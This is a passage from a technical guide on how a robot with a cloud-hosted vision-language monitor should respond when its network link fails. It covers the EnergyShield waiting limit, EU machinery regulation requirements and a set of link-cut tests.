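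On a road crossing, finishing the manoeuvre may be safer than stopping. The robot that loses its link 3 m into a 9 m road would take as long to go back as to drive on, because it would have to brake, reverse and speed up again. But driving on breaks the expiry rule, so the engineer should allow it only in marked places, with a time limit and working obstacle detection. The robot can avoid most of these cases by waiting at the kerb if recent verdicts have been late.

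The best response depends on where the robot is, so the engineer can store a response for each part of the route. A rule to stop everywhere could leave the robot in the middle of a road, as may have happened to Baidu's cars in Wuhan.

A link that fails and returns every few seconds could make the robot stop and start repeatedly. To prevent this, the conditions for resuming should be stricter than those for stopping. For example, the robot might brake as soon as a verdict expires but speed up again only after ten "normal" verdicts in a row have arrived on time, which takes about 5 s. If verdicts expire three times in ten minutes, it could stay at 1.0 m/s until the link has been stable for a while. The journey would take longer, but at that speed the robot could lose five replies in a row without stopping.

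### EnergyShield's limit on waiting

In *EnergyShield* (Odema, Ferlez and colleagues, 2023), a self-driving car saves energy by having a nearby server run its large neural-network controller. Before each request, a small onboard program calculates how long the car can safely wait for a reply. If no reply arrives in that time, the car runs the controller itself.

The calculation uses a barrier function, h, which is positive when the car is safe and zero at the boundary of the unsafe states:

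h = (σ cos(ξ/2) + 1 − σ)/r̄ − 1/r

Here r is the distance to the obstacle, r̄ is the radius of the area the car must stay out of, ξ is the car's direction relative to the obstacle, and σ is a constant between 0 and 1 chosen for the car. If r̄ is 4 m and σ is 0.5, a car driving directly away from the obstacle (ξ = 0) is safe at any distance over 4 m. A car heading straight for it (ξ = π) must be more than 8 m from it to have room to steer away.

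The safe waiting time ν is the solution of:

√2 · L_h · ‖f‖ · ν · e^(L_f ν) = h

‖f‖ measures how fast the car's position, direction and speed are changing. L_h limits how much h can change in response, and L_f limits how much the rate of change can vary. In an invented example where h is 0.3, √2 · L_h · ‖f‖ is 0.3 per second and L_f is 1 per second, the waiting time is 0.57 s. Without the exponential term it would be 1 s, so this term makes the limit more cautious.

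The simulated car works in steps of 20 ms. The software rounds 0.57 s down to 28 steps, then subtracts one to allow for the time it takes to estimate the car's state. This leaves 0.54 s. The request then proceeds as follows:

1. The software predicts how long the server will take. If the prediction exceeds the limit, the car doesn't send the request and runs the controller onboard.
2. While the car waits, it keeps its last steering and acceleration command.
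3. If the reply arrives in time, the car uses it. Otherwise, its own computer takes over when the limit expires.
4. A separate program, the controller shield, corrects commands that would make the car unsafe.

Odema and colleagues prove that this procedure keeps the car safe, provided the obstacle is stationary, the car moves exactly as the model predicts, the software knows the car's exact state and the onboard computer can produce a command within one step. They tested it in the driving simulator CARLA, on a 100 m track with four pedestrians as obstacles, with 35 runs per configuration. EnergyShield eliminated collisions for the controllers they tested and cut the neural networks' energy use by 24 to 54%. Near obstacles, the car did all its computing onboard.

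The simulator supplied the car's position and direction relative to the obstacle, so the tests don't show how well EnergyShield would work with errors in a real car's estimates. The obstacles were also stationary, which makes the result less relevant to a robot among moving people.

A robot with a cloud monitor faces a harder problem than the car in EnergyShield. EnergyShield has the obstacle's position, but the robot depends on its monitor to find the cement, so it has to allow for a hazard starting just beyond the pavement in its last image. The car can also run the same controller onboard, while a robot may be using the cloud because its VLM is too large for its own computer. In that case, the robot needs a smaller onboard monitor or a safe way to stop.

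The robot can still predict late replies. If recent replies have taken 2.6 s or more, the next verdict will probably arrive too late, so the robot should slow down before the current verdict expires. AESOP, published a year after EnergyShield, also limits the wait, but its limit K is a fixed bound on the reasoner's response time and doesn't depend on the distance to a hazard.

### What EU law and safety standards require

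The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery and will apply from 20 January 2027. Some notices, including Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*, give the original date of 14 January, which was later corrected. According to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), there is no transition period, but sellers can keep supplying machines that reached the market under the old directive before the regulation applies.

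The regulation excludes motor vehicles that have their own EU approval rules, so it doesn't cover most robotaxis. A pavement delivery robot probably counts as machinery, but its manufacturer should check the other exclusions.

Several requirements concern lost communication:

- A network interruption, the return of the connection or a fluctuation must not lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must not start unexpectedly or drop a load, and it must still be able to stop. Its protective devices must keep working or give a stop command.
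- A machine in automatic mode may restart without human action only if this doesn't create a hazard.
- A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a specified time.
- The control system of an autonomous mobile machine must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives it orders.

The first requirement allows a robot to do something other than stop when it loses its connection. If stopping in a road would be hazardous, the manufacturer has to find a safer response. The rule for remote-controlled machines is stricter and resembles a watchdog, but it applies when a person is driving the robot remotely, not when a cloud model only monitors it.

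The last requirement matters most for a cloud monitor. On a plain reading, an autonomous robot's own control system has to perform its safety functions, so the robot can't depend on a cloud model for them. It can use the cloud model for extra warnings.

Another rule may apply if the robot has a remote assistant. Where an autonomous machine needs a supervisory function, the supervisor may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive. The regulation defines the function as "non permanent" surveillance, so a brief gap in the video may be acceptable, but a robot that has lost contact with its supervisor for a long time should not carry on as normal.

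**Whether a VLM monitor is legally a safety function depends on what it does.** The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A monitor that only prevents damage to the robot may fall outside this definition. A monitor would probably fall within it if the manufacturer relies on it to keep the robot away from injured people or emergency workers, or if a "normal" verdict lets the robot drive at a speed that would otherwise endanger people. The robot would still depend on the monitor even if the manual called it "advisory".

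If the monitor performs a safety function, it may need an independent assessment. The regulation requires one for safety components and embedded systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Gowling WLG reads this as covering any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions. The wording seems narrower, since a VLM with fixed weights doesn't change through use, but the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A manufacturer should settle this with an assessment body before relying on the narrower reading.

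The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to AI safety components in machinery, according to Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion article critical of the change. The Commission has until August 2028 to add AI-specific requirements to the machinery rules. Meanwhile, manufacturers must still meet the existing machinery safety requirements, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The delay to the AI rules therefore does not justify omitting protection against lost communication.

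IEC 61784-3 applies to safety-relevant messages on industrial networks. It uses the black-channel approach, which treats the network as unreliable and has the devices at each end check the messages. An advisory VLM monitor doesn't have to follow the standard, but the standard's checks are useful for any remote monitor. If the monitor performs a safety function, checking messages is not enough, because a message can arrive on time and unchanged even when the model has mistaken wet cement for dry pavement.

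ISO 3691-4, a standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires that a truck can brake within the range at which it detects people. This requirement doesn't depend on a VLM, so a warehouse robot's scanner and brakes should meet it with the cloud monitor switched off. The standard doesn't cover delivery robots on public pavements.

### Testing with the link cut

The engineer should test the whole robot, because a software test can miss a slow brake or a stop signal that never reaches the motors. A plastic sheet on a closed track can stand in for wet cement. A test server can return verdicts at set times, so that the model's mistakes don't affect the results.

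The worst moment to cut the link is just after the robot accepts a "normal" verdict on an image taken slightly more than 6 m from the sheet. The robot then has no warning of the hazard, and only the watchdog can stop it.

| Test | What the engineer does | Correct result at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Link cut | Blocks all messages at the worst moment | The robot stops at least 0.5 m before the sheet |
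| One-way failure | Blocks only images, then only verdicts, while heartbeats continue | The robot stops in time in both cases |
| Delay | Raises the reply time from 2.0 s to 2.5 s, then to 2.7 s | It keeps driving at 2.5 s but brakes at 2.7 s |
| Loss | Drops one reply, then two in a row | It keeps driving after one loss but brakes after two |
| Replay | Sends "normal" verdicts recorded on an earlier drive | It ignores them and brakes |
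| Late batch | Holds replies back for 10 s, then releases them together | It stays stopped until current verdicts arrive |
| Server overload | Sends as many requests as the whole fleet would | It brakes if verdicts arrive too late |
| Flickering link | Disconnects the link for 1 s in every 10 s | It brakes at first, then settles at the lower speed |

These results assume that the robot's fallback is to stop at once. If it has a different fallback on part of its route, the engineer should repeat the tests there. A legged robot should stay upright, an arm should keep hold of its load, and a robot on a mock crossing should finish crossing and stop beyond the kerb.

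In the link-cut test, the engineer should block messages silently as well as switch off the radio. Switching off the radio may produce an immediate error, while silent blocking checks that the robot can handle a lost link without one. A brief cut may block both a reply already on its way and an image the robot is trying to send. With a 2.0 s reply time, the loss of the image doesn't show up until about 2 s later, so the recording should continue after the link returns.

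The overload test should include the server's queue. Processing an image whose verdict can't arrive within 3.07 s of capture only delays newer images. If inference and the reply together take 0.6 s, the server should discard any image that is already 2.5 s old.

**The robot should travel no more than 5.5 m from the point where it took the last "normal" image to the point where it stops.** The distance it travels after the link is cut is less useful because it depends on when the cut happens. A correctly working robot travels another 2.5 m if the engineer cuts the link just after a verdict arrives, but only 1.75 m if the cut comes just before the next verdict. The log should therefore record the robot's position and the time at image capture, at the stop command and at standstill.

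One successful stop proves little, because even a robot that passes 60 independent link-cut tests could have a true failure rate of up to about 5%, at 95% confidence. To test the software, engineers can cut the link hundreds of times at random moments with the wheels off the ground. They can then test braking on the track with a full load, on a slope and on wet ground. They should repeat the tests after changing the model, the network equipment or the software that handles verdicts.

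The robot can also check its watchdog at the start of each day. While the robot is stationary, the software withholds verdicts and confirms that the stop signal reaches the motor controller within 3.07 s of the last image. If the signal doesn't arrive in time, the robot stays where it is until someone repairs the fault.
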